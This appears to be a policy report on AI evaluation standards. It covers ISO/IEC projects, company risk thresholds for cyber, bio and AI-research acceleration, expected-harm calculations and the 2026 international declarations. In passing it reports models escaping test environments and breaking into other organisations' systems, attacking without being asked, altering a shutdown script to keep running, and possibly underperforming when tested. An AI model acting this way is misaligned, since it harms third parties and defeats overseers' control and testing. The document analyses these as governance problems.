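4. National standards bodies vote on a near-final version. Two thirds of the committee's voting members must approve, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against.
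5. ISO publishes the standard, sometimes after one more vote.

This takes up to 36 months by default and nine at the fastest, according to Standards Norway's *Opplæringstrinn II*. The AI committee often needs the full time. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) gave itself 36 months, until October 2026, just to add generative AI to its standard vocabulary. Computer Weekly's *Singapore pushes for global standard to test generative AI* (2026) reports that Ng Cher Pong, who heads Singapore's media and technology regulator, told the committee in April 2026 that it must not move at a "glacial pace".

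### Projects on testing

The committee's main work on testing is a series of technical specifications, which are less formal than full standards. ISO listed most of these projects in June 2026, and IEC (2026) published the last one in July.

| Document | Subject | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published November 2025 |
| TS 42119-3 | Checking that systems meet their requirements | Awaiting final approval |
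| TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | Early drafting |
| TS 42119-8 | Testing generative AI that produces text | Early drafting |
| TR 42106 | Graded benchmarking | Published July 2026 |

The overview probably took nearly four years. AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC NP TS 12831* lists what seems to be the same project, under an earlier number, in January 2022. In the business plan, a specification for testing systems that keep learning after release is more than five years away.

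None of these documents appears to tie a particular test to a particular harm. Testers who follow the overview identify a system's risks and choose suitable techniques, according to ISO (2025). Two testers worried about the same harm could therefore choose different techniques. The red-teaming project covers all types of AI system, and the report on graded benchmarking covers only whether such benchmarking is feasible. The committee comes closest to a standard for one harm in its work on bias, but its published specification on treating unwanted bias is for systems that classify cases or predict numbers, such as credit scores, rather than for chatbots.

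TS 42119-8 is the most relevant to language models. Singapore proposed it, and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls it the first international standard of its kind. The proposal, in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, mentions the risks of invented facts, toxic text, misinformation, bias and leaks of sensitive data. It covers benchmarks and red teaming, including how to interpret and document the results. Unlike China's standard, it would deliberately set no quantities, such as a minimum number of prompts. Leaving out numbers should make the specification last longer, but it makes results harder to compare.

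The proposal cites the International Network's first two joint exercises as examples of current practice. Fort recommended a similar route, from the safety institutes to ISO and the IEC. If the proposal succeeds, China will have had a vote on methods that began in the International Network, although it isn't a member.

In October 2026, BSI, Britain's national standards body, launched assurance schemes for language model performance, high-risk biometrics and product risk management, according to *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026).

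### Agreements among developers and among evaluators

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of frontier models, has mostly published shared vocabulary and descriptions of current practice. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* addresses substantial differences in the methods, purposes and terminology of developers' tests. Its companion taxonomy for biology sorts evaluations by method and domain. This could become a table of which tests to run for each biological risk, but so far it only gives developers common names for their tests.

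The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes several types of assessment, including one that compares a new model with an older one. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, its developer may infer that the risk is lower. The EU's Code allows a similar argument for models that are "similarly safe or safer", but adds further conditions. The method depends on a sound assessment of the older model, and developers can't use it to show that the most capable model yet is safe.

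The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* found "little scientific consensus" on how to measure particular safety concerns. In June 2025, the Forum still considered the choice of baseline an open question that might benefit from common practices across the industry (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). Two companies with identical test results could therefore report different amounts of added risk if one compared its model with a web search and the other with an older chatbot.

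Independent evaluation organisations founded a separate group, the AI Evaluator Forum, in December 2025 to agree on shared standards. Evaluators need common terms of access as much as common tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found a month later that standards for how companies should work with outside assessors were still "nascent". Companies usually grant access to private information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Companies can also influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. An evaluator that insists on better terms may lose the work to one that doesn't, so evaluators have good reason to set their terms together.

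### Whether industry standards are weak

Critics of industry-led standards object that companies will be "checking their own homework", a practice that Brundage and colleagues say has a poor record in other industries. The example of AILuminate partly supports this objection. Its contributors include employees of Google, Meta and NVIDIA, and one of the working group's three chairs is from Google. Companies that sponsored the project could choose to have their systems included in the first set of results. Every grade below "Excellent" depends on how other systems perform, so many products could be graded "Good" even if the whole industry were unsafe.

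AILuminate is stricter than several official schemes in important ways. MLCommons chooses the prompts, graders and grade boundaries, whereas the EU's Code lets developers choose their own tests and thresholds. MLCommons also publishes results for each hazard, and can permanently ban a system whose developer advertises a grade earned with different safeguards. It set the standard for "Excellent" higher than any system had achieved at the time, which suggests that it wasn't only trying to make its members look good.

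The criticism applies better to the Frontier Model Forum. Its members know more about testing frontier models than almost anyone, but the documents described here do not set any test that a member could fail.

Defenders of industry standards reply that companies bring expertise and hidden test sets that public bodies lack. MLCommons' work shows that the expertise is real. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that MLCommons found faults in its earlier benchmark that could have given people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on AILuminate to fix them. Ghosh and colleagues list many possible faults and the remedies MLCommons did and didn't adopt. For example, it barred suppliers from selling the same prompts to others, but did not search the web for copies.

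The claim about hidden test sets is weaker than it was, because the American agencies have cyber tests that are classified and the European Commission is paying for private ones. Hidden prompts may also not stay hidden. When MLCommons tests a model on the developer's own computers, the developer receives every prompt and could save them. Public bodies that test models in the same way have the same problem, but the EU's new regulation lets the Commission make a developer switch off logs that would reveal the prompts, while MLCommons has to rely on its rules and the threat of a ban.

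*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes an encouraging precedent for industry-led safety inspection. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, now part of a well-known system of safety inspection. But boiler owners had a strong interest in inspection because an explosion would destroy their own property. If a criminal uses a chatbot to attack a hospital, most of the damage falls on people who have no contract with the developer. Industry standards are therefore likely to be stronger for faults that annoy customers than for disasters that mostly hurt other people.

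Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise modelled on the American board that oversees financial auditors. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would write the standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This would use private expertise without giving companies the final say.

### Which tests can be public

Openly documented tests work best when the harm is in the answer itself, as with hate speech, defamation, privacy violations and bad advice. A standards body can publish the definitions, the scoring rules and many examples without helping anyone cause harm. Testers need to hide only the questions in current use, and can publish them after retiring them.

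Publishing test questions about biological and chemical weapons can be dangerous, because a good question may tell an attacker which step matters, and the answer may be a working recipe. Cyber tests that use unpatched flaws carry a similar risk, though puzzles based on old flaws can safely be public. Retiring a dangerous question from a test doesn't make it harmless. ISO sells its documents to anyone, so another body would have to hold these tasks.

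## A method for common thresholds in cyber, biology and automated AI research

Even a perfect common test would not settle which result should make a developer add safeguards or hold a model back. For the most severe harms, each company still sets its own threshold, and the EU's Code of Practice allows this. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to turn the companies' thresholds into common minimum standards that outsiders could check and any company could exceed. They propose a provisional threshold for cyberattacks and a fairly complete one for AI that speeds up AI research, but none for biological weapons.

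### What the companies have promised

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. The scores measure written promises rather than what companies do.

None of the 12 companies stated its maximum acceptable risk in terms of both probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say how likely such harm would have to be before it held a model back. Some companies also judge their own risk relative to competitors. In the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a rival developed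 the same dangerous abilities without equivalent protection. A common minimum would limit how far companies could lower their safeguards in response to competitors.

In spring 2026, the cyber thresholds of three leading companies were as follows:

| Company and level | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
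| OpenAI, High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of all severities in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Anthropic | No threshold |

Google DeepMind's threshold depends on damage and OpenAI's on ability, so a model could be "High" under OpenAI's rules without meeting Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic described cyberattack as a possible serious risk but didn't settle on a threshold. In February 2026 it dropped the category from its main framework, though it kept running cyber tests. It also has a separate compliance framework, which Anterola and colleagues don't compare. As a signatory of the EU's Code, Anthropic has to define risk tiers for cyberattack somewhere.

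The difference had practical consequences in April 2026. On UK AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed every step in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classified the model as High, added safeguards and started an access programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed every step in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic's main framework had no cyber threshold.

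OpenAI has not changed the substance of its Critical level since 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early critique, called that level "extremely high", but a model reached it within 17 months. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeated the definition and said the company could not rule out that its Astra model met it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra did.

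Two days later, OpenAI released the model broadly with stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI restricted Astra's most powerful cyber abilities and acknowledged that this would also prevent some legitimate defensive work. Crossing the threshold therefore led to restrictions on the release but did not stop it.

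The threshold also affected development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training, prompted by the Astra results and the attack on Hugging Face. According to the paper, the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. OpenAI also plans to revise its framework. A rival with no equivalent threshold could avoid the delay and the extra computing.

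### The expected harm from one kind of attack

To compare a threshold based on ability with one based on damage, Anterola and colleagues convert both into expected harm. They divide cybercrime into ten routes, such as phishing, and calculate for each one:

harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

AI's contribution is the harm with AI minus the harm without it, summed over all routes. A multiplier then adjusts the result for how the developer releases the model.

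One route covers ransomware attacks on large companies and takeovers of their networks. Without AI, the paper's figures give:

50,000 attempts × 0.50 × $4 million = $100 billion a year

The paper then supposes that anyone can use a model as capable as Mythos Preview through a public API, a connection that lets customers run the model on the developer's computers. It assumes 10% more attempts, 60% of which succeed:

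5,000 extra attempts × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| $500 billion of cybercrime damage a year across all routes | Published estimate, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| Attempts, success rate and damage without AI | Chosen by the researchers so that the ten routes add up to $500 billion |
| 10% more attempts | Assumption |
| 60% success | Mythos Preview's six successes in ten attempts on the simulated network |
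| Release multiplier | Assumption |

The 60% is the only input that comes from testing a model, and using it as a success rate against real companies is an assumption. Because it is based on only ten attempts, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%, which would put the added harm between $5 billion and $18 billion.

Modelling choices matter even more. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers multiply the success rates for each stage of such an attack and get an overall rate of 8.4% instead of 60%. That would reduce the $12 billion to about $1.7 billion. They note this sevenfold gap but don't resolve it. The $12 billion also assumes that existing attackers gain nothing from the model. If their success rate rose to 60% too, all 55,000 attempts would cause $132 billion of harm, and AI's contribution would be $32 billion.

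The release multipliers produce these results:

| Release | Multiplier for this route | Added harm, this route | Added harm, all ten routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | 2 | $24 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | $12 billion | $67.9 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | 0.55 | $6.6 billion | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted customers | 0.009 | $0.11 billion | $0.32 billion |
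| Internal use only | About 0 | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

The researchers chose the multipliers that determine the order of the rows, so this table is not evidence that vetting customers works. The calculation is more useful in reverse, to work out how effective safeguards need to be. To bring the total below $1 billion, safeguards would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public API gives them (1 ÷ 67.9). An auditor could then ask a company for evidence that it meets this target, such as how often false identities pass its checks, how often jailbreaks succeed and how often criminals take over customers' accounts.

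The last row is the most doubtful because its multiplier accounts for dishonest employees and theft of the model, but not for a model that attacks someone without being asked. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did this in July 2026 during internal testing.

The totals also don't account for defence. Companies can use the same models to find and fix flaws, and Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most mature against phishing, fraud and common malware, which make up much of the total. If defensive AI prevented 75% of the added harm from low-skill attacks, the total for a public API would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion.

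### The yardstick in two state laws

The $1 billion benchmark comes from California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks for catastrophic risks, which they define as risks that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The laws specify the size of a catastrophe but set no numerical limit on its probability.

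They don't create a common threshold either. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises less in its framework therefore has fewer commitments it can be fined for breaking. Companies have also begun to write separate documents for regulators. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's Code.

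SB 53's $1 billion benchmark fits the expected-harm model badly because it applies to the damage from a single incident, while the model adds up a year of attacks, most of them small. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use the figure only as a rough reference point, but the mismatch is large enough to change the conclusion. Successful attacks cause more than $1 billion of damage on average in only two of the ten routes, and the paper's inputs imply that a public API would add about 0.0026 such attacks a year, or one every 380 years.

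The model's inputs are only loosely based on past experience. For the same two routes, they imply about seven attacks a year costing at least $3 billion each, even without AI. Researchers could check that figure against records of real attacks before a regulator relies on the model.

### A first threshold for cyberattack

Under the proposed minimum threshold for cyber, a model would need stronger safeguards once its rate of completing all 32 steps of the simulated attack was distinguishable from zero. This threshold doesn't depend on any of the dollar amounts above. Testers would give every model 100 million tokens per attempt and the same surrounding software, and would announce the number of attempts in advance. No model had completed the attack before 2026, so the researchers see the first success as a clear change in ability, which is easier to defend as a threshold than an arbitrary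 score.

The paper is right to separate the threshold from the harm estimate, because the two lead to different conclusions. Under its assumptions, a model that failed all ten attempts would still add $49.9 billion of harm a year, mostly through phishing, fraud and common malware. If the threshold were based on expected harm, earlier models should already have crossed it. The threshold instead detects a new ability to break into company networks, which is a narrower concern than cybercrime as a whole.

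The rule also has a statistical flaw. To avoid relying on one lucky attempt, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. With the type of interval they chose, a single success is always enough. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of 0.25%. A model with a 2% chance of completing the attack on each attempt would therefore cross the threshold 18% of the time with ten attempts but 87% of the time with 100.

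A policy body could fix this by requiring the lower end of the interval to be above a specific level, such as 5%. Mythos Preview would still cross the threshold, since its interval starts at about 26%. GPT-5.5 would not cross it without more successful attempts, since its interval starts at about 3%.

Two models had already passed the proposed threshold before the paper appeared in July 2026, so the threshold does little to distinguish between today's strongest models. The paper describes two higher levels, one for finding flaws autonomously and one for complete attacks on well-defended targets. For the first, it suggests CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks based on real software flaws, but it gives no score at which either level would begin. Decisions about models such as Astra depend on these higher levels, and other countries can't use the US government's classified threshold instead.

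### Why biology gets no number

The companies' lower thresholds for biological weapons are more alike than their cyber thresholds. All three roughly cover models that significantly help people with limited expertise or resources make a known weapon. But Anthropic has said that it is hard to judge confidently whether a model passes its own lower threshold. It has also said that many models already meet its higher threshold if the wording is taken literally, and that it will probably revise the text. Similar wording is therefore a weak basis for a common standard.

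Anterola and colleagues apply the same method as for cyber and divide a biological attack into six stages. The main obstacle is information at some stages and practical skill, physical access or official controls at others. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each stage, given that the attacker has completed the previous ones. The researchers put no numbers into this formula because almost none are available. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for anyone to calculate a success rate from past cases, which people can try to do for ransomware.

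They found no test that covers the whole sequence, that several organisations have validated and that current models have not mastered. Leading models score about 52% on a written test of practical virology, compared with about 22% for experts, but that test covers only part of the problem.

Anthropic's trials with human participants come closer. People's scores for written plans were 1.82 times as high with help from Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with help from Opus 4.5, just below the company's warning level of 2. The next model appeared slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so the rise and the fall may both be due to chance. A model might also perform worse because it detects that it is being tested.

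For a future threshold, the paper proposes that experts estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and that a computer run many simulations to combine the estimates and their uncertainty. The threshold might apply if the overall chance of success at least doubled at the 90th percentile of the simulations. This is cautious because roughly one simulation in ten could be enough to trigger it. The help would also have to be concentrated at the stages where practical and physical obstacles matter most.

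The reason given for that last condition is partly wrong. The researchers argue that gains at the information stages leave the overall chance of success unchanged, but that chance is the product of the chances at each stage, so doubling any one of them doubles it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that planning succeeds half the time and everything after it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. A model that made planning certain to succeed would double the overall chance from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000, though the risk would still be small. A policy body would have to decide whether its threshold depends on the relative increase or on the absolute risk, since the two can lead to opposite conclusions.

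More laboratory trials like the one by Hong and colleagues would help because they measure practical work directly, but they would need to be larger to give a clear answer.

### A break in the trend of AI progress

The third threshold is for AI that automates AI research. Faster progress could increase every other risk because defences would have less time to adapt. But nobody can list the routes to harm well enough to calculate expected damage. The companies instead define their thresholds by the speed of progress. Anthropic's applies if AI's contribution doubles the normal rate of progress, measured over a year. OpenAI's applies if developing a new generation of models takes one fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. Google DeepMind refers only to progress "substantially accelerating".

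Anterola and colleagues show that the first two can amount to the same thing if "several months" means three. They measure how much progress a company makes beyond its normal trend:

extra progress = (speed relative to trend − 1) × time in years

- Anthropic: (2 − 1) × 1 = 1
- OpenAI: (5 − 1) × 0.25 = 1

Either way, the company gains an extra year of normal progress. The paper therefore proposes a common threshold of at least five times the normal speed over at least three months. It measures progress by comparing each new model with the same company's earlier ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

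Anthropic's score on its own version of the index rose from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 161 for Mythos Preview 134 days later. That is 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4. Mythos Preview would have needed a gain of about 30 points, rather than 16, to cross the threshold.

This is the easiest of the three thresholds to apply, but it would miss a slower acceleration that lasts longer. A company that progressed at three times its normal speed for a year would gain two extra years of progress, twice the amount implied by Anthropic's or OpenAI's threshold, without reaching five times the normal speed. A limit on extra progress would catch both cases.

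The measurement has other weaknesses. The normal trend in the Anthropic example comes from just two models, and the researchers had to read the scores off a company document. More computing power could break the trend without any contribution from automated AI research, although the paper reasonably argues that such a jump would be worrying whatever caused it. Companies might also delay releases to make progress look slower, so an auditor would need to know when each model became available internally.

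The test also detects acceleration only after it has happened, when the developer may already be using the new model to speed up work on the next one. A policy body that wanted advance warning would need an additional, lower threshold.

### Problems that risk modellers have not solved

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and risk. The paper supports models that connect AI abilities to real damage, but the unsolved problems it lists apply closely to the cyber estimate.

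One problem is that most models treat their inputs as independent. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection, so the chances of success on different tasks tend to rise together. Modelling these links is hard because their number grows quickly, from ten possible pairs with five inputs to 45 with ten. Anterola and colleagues add up their ten routes as if they were separate, although passwords stolen in one kind of attack often make another possible.

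Most risk models also describe risk at only one point in time, but defenders fix flaws and attackers change their methods, sometimes during a single attack. The workshop participants wanted teams to update their risk models after important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI model, and not only on fixed dates. Many doubted that the field had enough resources to keep up.

A threshold also needs to reflect the worst plausible outcomes, but Jackson and colleagues warn that many risk models give only a lower bound because they leave out so many scenarios. The cyber estimate is even harder to interpret because it ignores defensive AI, which makes it too high. It also assumes that attacks grow only in proportion to today's numbers, which could make it far too low if AI agents start launching attacks at machine speed.

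The most basic problem is checking a model against reality. Insurers can compare their flood models with past floods, but the AI catastrophes that these models describe have not happened. Even ordinary cybercrime offers only a weak check. The estimated $67.9 billion of added harm is about 14% of the $500 billion baseline, which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so an increase of that size might not be detectable in the totals. Trials that test one step of a model at a time are more promising.

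Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing several models built on different assumptions instead of looking for a single best one. Two teams might disagree about the damage in dollars but agree on which safeguard would reduce it most. That could be enough for many decisions, but not for setting a threshold of $1 billion. In the ransomware example, three defensible calculations gave $1.7 billion, $12 billion and $32 billion.

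Some participants thought developers should produce the first risk model and outside evaluators should challenge it. They also favoured publishing the main conclusions while giving sensitive details only to trusted bodies. The report adds that an organisation should not advise a developer and later audit it, though this overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field. The nonprofit SaferAI developed the method behind the cyber calculation and leads the risk modelling for the EU's CBRN tests. Its staff also co-wrote the workshop report and carried out the comparison of 12 company frameworks, including one that SaferAI had helped G42 write.

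## The international declarations of autumn 2026

In September 2026, the leaders of 20 countries asked UN members to consider creating an institution that could convene states when an AI model crosses a capability threshold. Governments had not agreed on any such threshold. The leaders were responding to incidents that summer in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, gives the same reason for taking AI to the UN Security Council. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), he writes that both companies had already promised to secure their models better, and that it would be naive to think governments know about every incident.

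### Three demands in the Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, led the first declaration. The text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is dated 21 September and makes three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and evaluation by qualified outsiders with enough access to assess the risks.
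2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

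The first demand should have been addressed to governments rather than companies, because a company can promise to test its models but only a government can make testing mandatory. The EU has already done so, so for its members this demand mostly repeats existing law. It would be a much bigger change in countries that rely on voluntary agreements with developers.

In the third demand, verification means checking that companies and countries have done what they promised. The leaders asked states only to "explore" an institution with this power, and didn't specify which harms it should cover or which tests it should use. The institution would therefore have to start by settling all six layers of agreement, from the list of harms to the form of the report.

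Published counts of the signatories differ. The Finnish president's office announced 22 leaders from 20 countries in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). This matches the names under the text, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries plus the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, perhaps because another country had joined. The Call stayed open for endorsement. Komaitis (2026) put the total at more than 30 by mid-October in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, while Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026) gave only an approximate figure of 30 on 2 November.

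| | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Declaration, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates; also the European Commission | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom |
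| Companies | None | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia |

The column for the Call lists the first signatories. Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among them on 22 September. The Call therefore began without the two countries that dominate AI development or the British institute that has done much of the public work on testing frontier models.

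### The Security Council hears from the companies

Two days after the Call, the Security Council met to discuss AI. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, had asked for the meeting. Barrot invited the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's models had attacked.

According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying governments of incidents that matter to global security. He also suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

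Clément Delangue of Hugging Face made the most concrete suggestion, which was to require companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Evaluators could use these to find out how an attack happened, much as they read transcripts to find faults in a test. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of an AI incident. Without one, two countries could report the same event differently or not at all.

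Governments were less united. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported that the United States and China remained divided over whether AI needed global guardrails or should be left largely to market forces. Xinhua's Chinese-language report summarises what the five permanent members told the Council:

- France urged countries to write rules together within the UN and build a global system of governance.
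- Britain wanted governments to ensure that AI was safe and that AI companies were transparent.
- China called for solidarity and for equal weight on development and security.
- The United States, represented by Michael Kratsios, argued that fast progress at the frontier was no reason to press pause.
- Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls, with any international dialogue based on consensus and held between governments.

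Any of these five countries can veto a Council resolution. Russia's position is hard to reconcile with an institution that verifies what happens inside a country, and the American position is hard to reconcile with one that could delay a model's release. A binding testing standard from the Council therefore seems very unlikely. Amodei's narrow agreement on biological weapons would have a better chance, though a ban on misuse wouldn't establish how to test models for that risk.

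### What the Paris Declaration commits its signatories to

On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers in Paris and by video. They produced a second declaration, which France calls the Paris Call and the Dutch government calls the Paris Declaration. The full text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

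Policymakers, researchers and developers committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They gave priority to dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, and to risks such as loss of control that come from growing autonomy or from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The list resembles the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice but leaves out harmful manipulation. Privacy and discrimination are also missing, although the signatories did not rule out adding other harms.

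The strength of the promises varies a good deal:

| Subject | What the signatories agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation framework | They are "committed to establishing" one | Who will write it |
| Test results | They "agree to publish" non-sensitive findings in a standard format | The format, and who decides what is sensitive |
| Public repository | They will create one, which "could" hold red-teaming protocols, benchmark tools and test results | Who will host it, and what it must contain |
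| International Network | They "recognize the role" it can play in making results comparable | Any specific task |
| Shutdown | Developers "commit to implement" ways to shut down models, including in training and internal use | How anyone will check that these work |
| Outside evaluation | Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Who decides when it is appropriate |
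| Incident reports | They "recognize the value" of stronger arrangements | Whether to create a new mechanism |
| Whistleblowers | Governments "commit to offer" secure, confidential channels | Which body will receive the reports |

None of these promises has a deadline, a budget or a named body responsible for keeping it. The first three would matter most for standardisation. The promise on test results is the easiest to check, because in a year anyone will be able to see whether the signatories have published results in a common format.

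Agreeing on that format will take work, because in February the International Network's members had still not decided how flexible a reporting template should be. If the format requires only a summary and a score, readers won't be able to compare results from different protocols.

The repository is also limited to "non-sensitive" content, so it will probably contain least about the harms that worry the signatories most, such as biological weapons. The signatories saw value in companies and governments sharing "material precursor signals of serious harm", which could include an alarming test result. But they promised only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

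The developers' firmest promise was about shutdown. It covers training and internal use, where the EU's law may not apply and where the summer's incidents began. But it applies only to operations within the developer's control, so it doesn't cover copies of a model that other people have downloaded. The developers also didn't promise to test whether their shutdown mechanisms work. China's latest safety framework describes models that altered a shutdown script to keep running, so a common test of shutdown would be useful.

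The signatories also committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities. This adds nothing in a country whose authorities have no such standards, and a company could comply strictly in two countries and still run different tests in each. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes in its standfirst that the signed text contains no shared risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA said that the text lacked teeth.

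Five of the nine governments had signed the Call for Control seven weeks earlier. In Paris they accepted a text that left out mandatory testing before release and the international institution, most likely because developers were also signing and would not have agreed to the stronger wording. In return, the governments got specific promises from some developers, which the Call had not secured.

### Who signed in Paris and who didn't

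The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups or researchers' organisations, including SaferAI and Bengio's LawZero. The Dutch version, published the next morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain and drops the Japanese company Sakana AI, without explanation.

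The wording also changed. The Canadian version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas that urgently need results. The Dutch version and the one in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification. The addition makes little practical difference because none of the commitments that follow deals with verification.

Neither the United States nor China signed, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Stanciuc reported that Google and Meta did not sign either. Of the six companies that had signed the White House accord in September, only OpenAI and Anthropic are on the Paris list, which includes no Chinese developers. The promised repository would therefore lack the results of several leading companies even if every signatory contributed.

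Only four of the International Network's ten members signed in Paris: Britain, Canada, France and Japan. Singapore, which wrote most of the protocol for the Network's joint tests, did not. But Singapore, Australia, Kenya and the European Commission had signed the Call, so they don't necessarily oppose the idea. Only South Korea and the United States are missing from both published lists. The Paris signatories can't assign work to the Network by themselves, which may be why they only recognised the role it "can play".

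The United States did join a different declaration a week later. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports that the declaration's aim is to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. The other signatories were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Six members of the International Network thus agreed with one another, and with India, on protecting AI technology. The American government therefore seems to have stayed out of the other two declarations more because of their content than because of a general dislike of joint declarations.

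### Britain's G20 plans and its agreements with Canada and Norway

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that he would make AI central to the presidency, and Stanciuc reported that Burnham wanted to broker a global AI agreement. After the Paris meeting, the British government planned to take international AI standards to the G20, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

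The G20's one big advantage over the Paris group is that the United States, China and India all belong to it. Those three countries are also the main obstacle to agreement, because the G20 works by consensus. Its ministers' September statement on technology kept to much easier subjects. A realistic aim for 2027 might be a common format for reporting tests, since governments could adopt one without giving up control over thresholds or releases.

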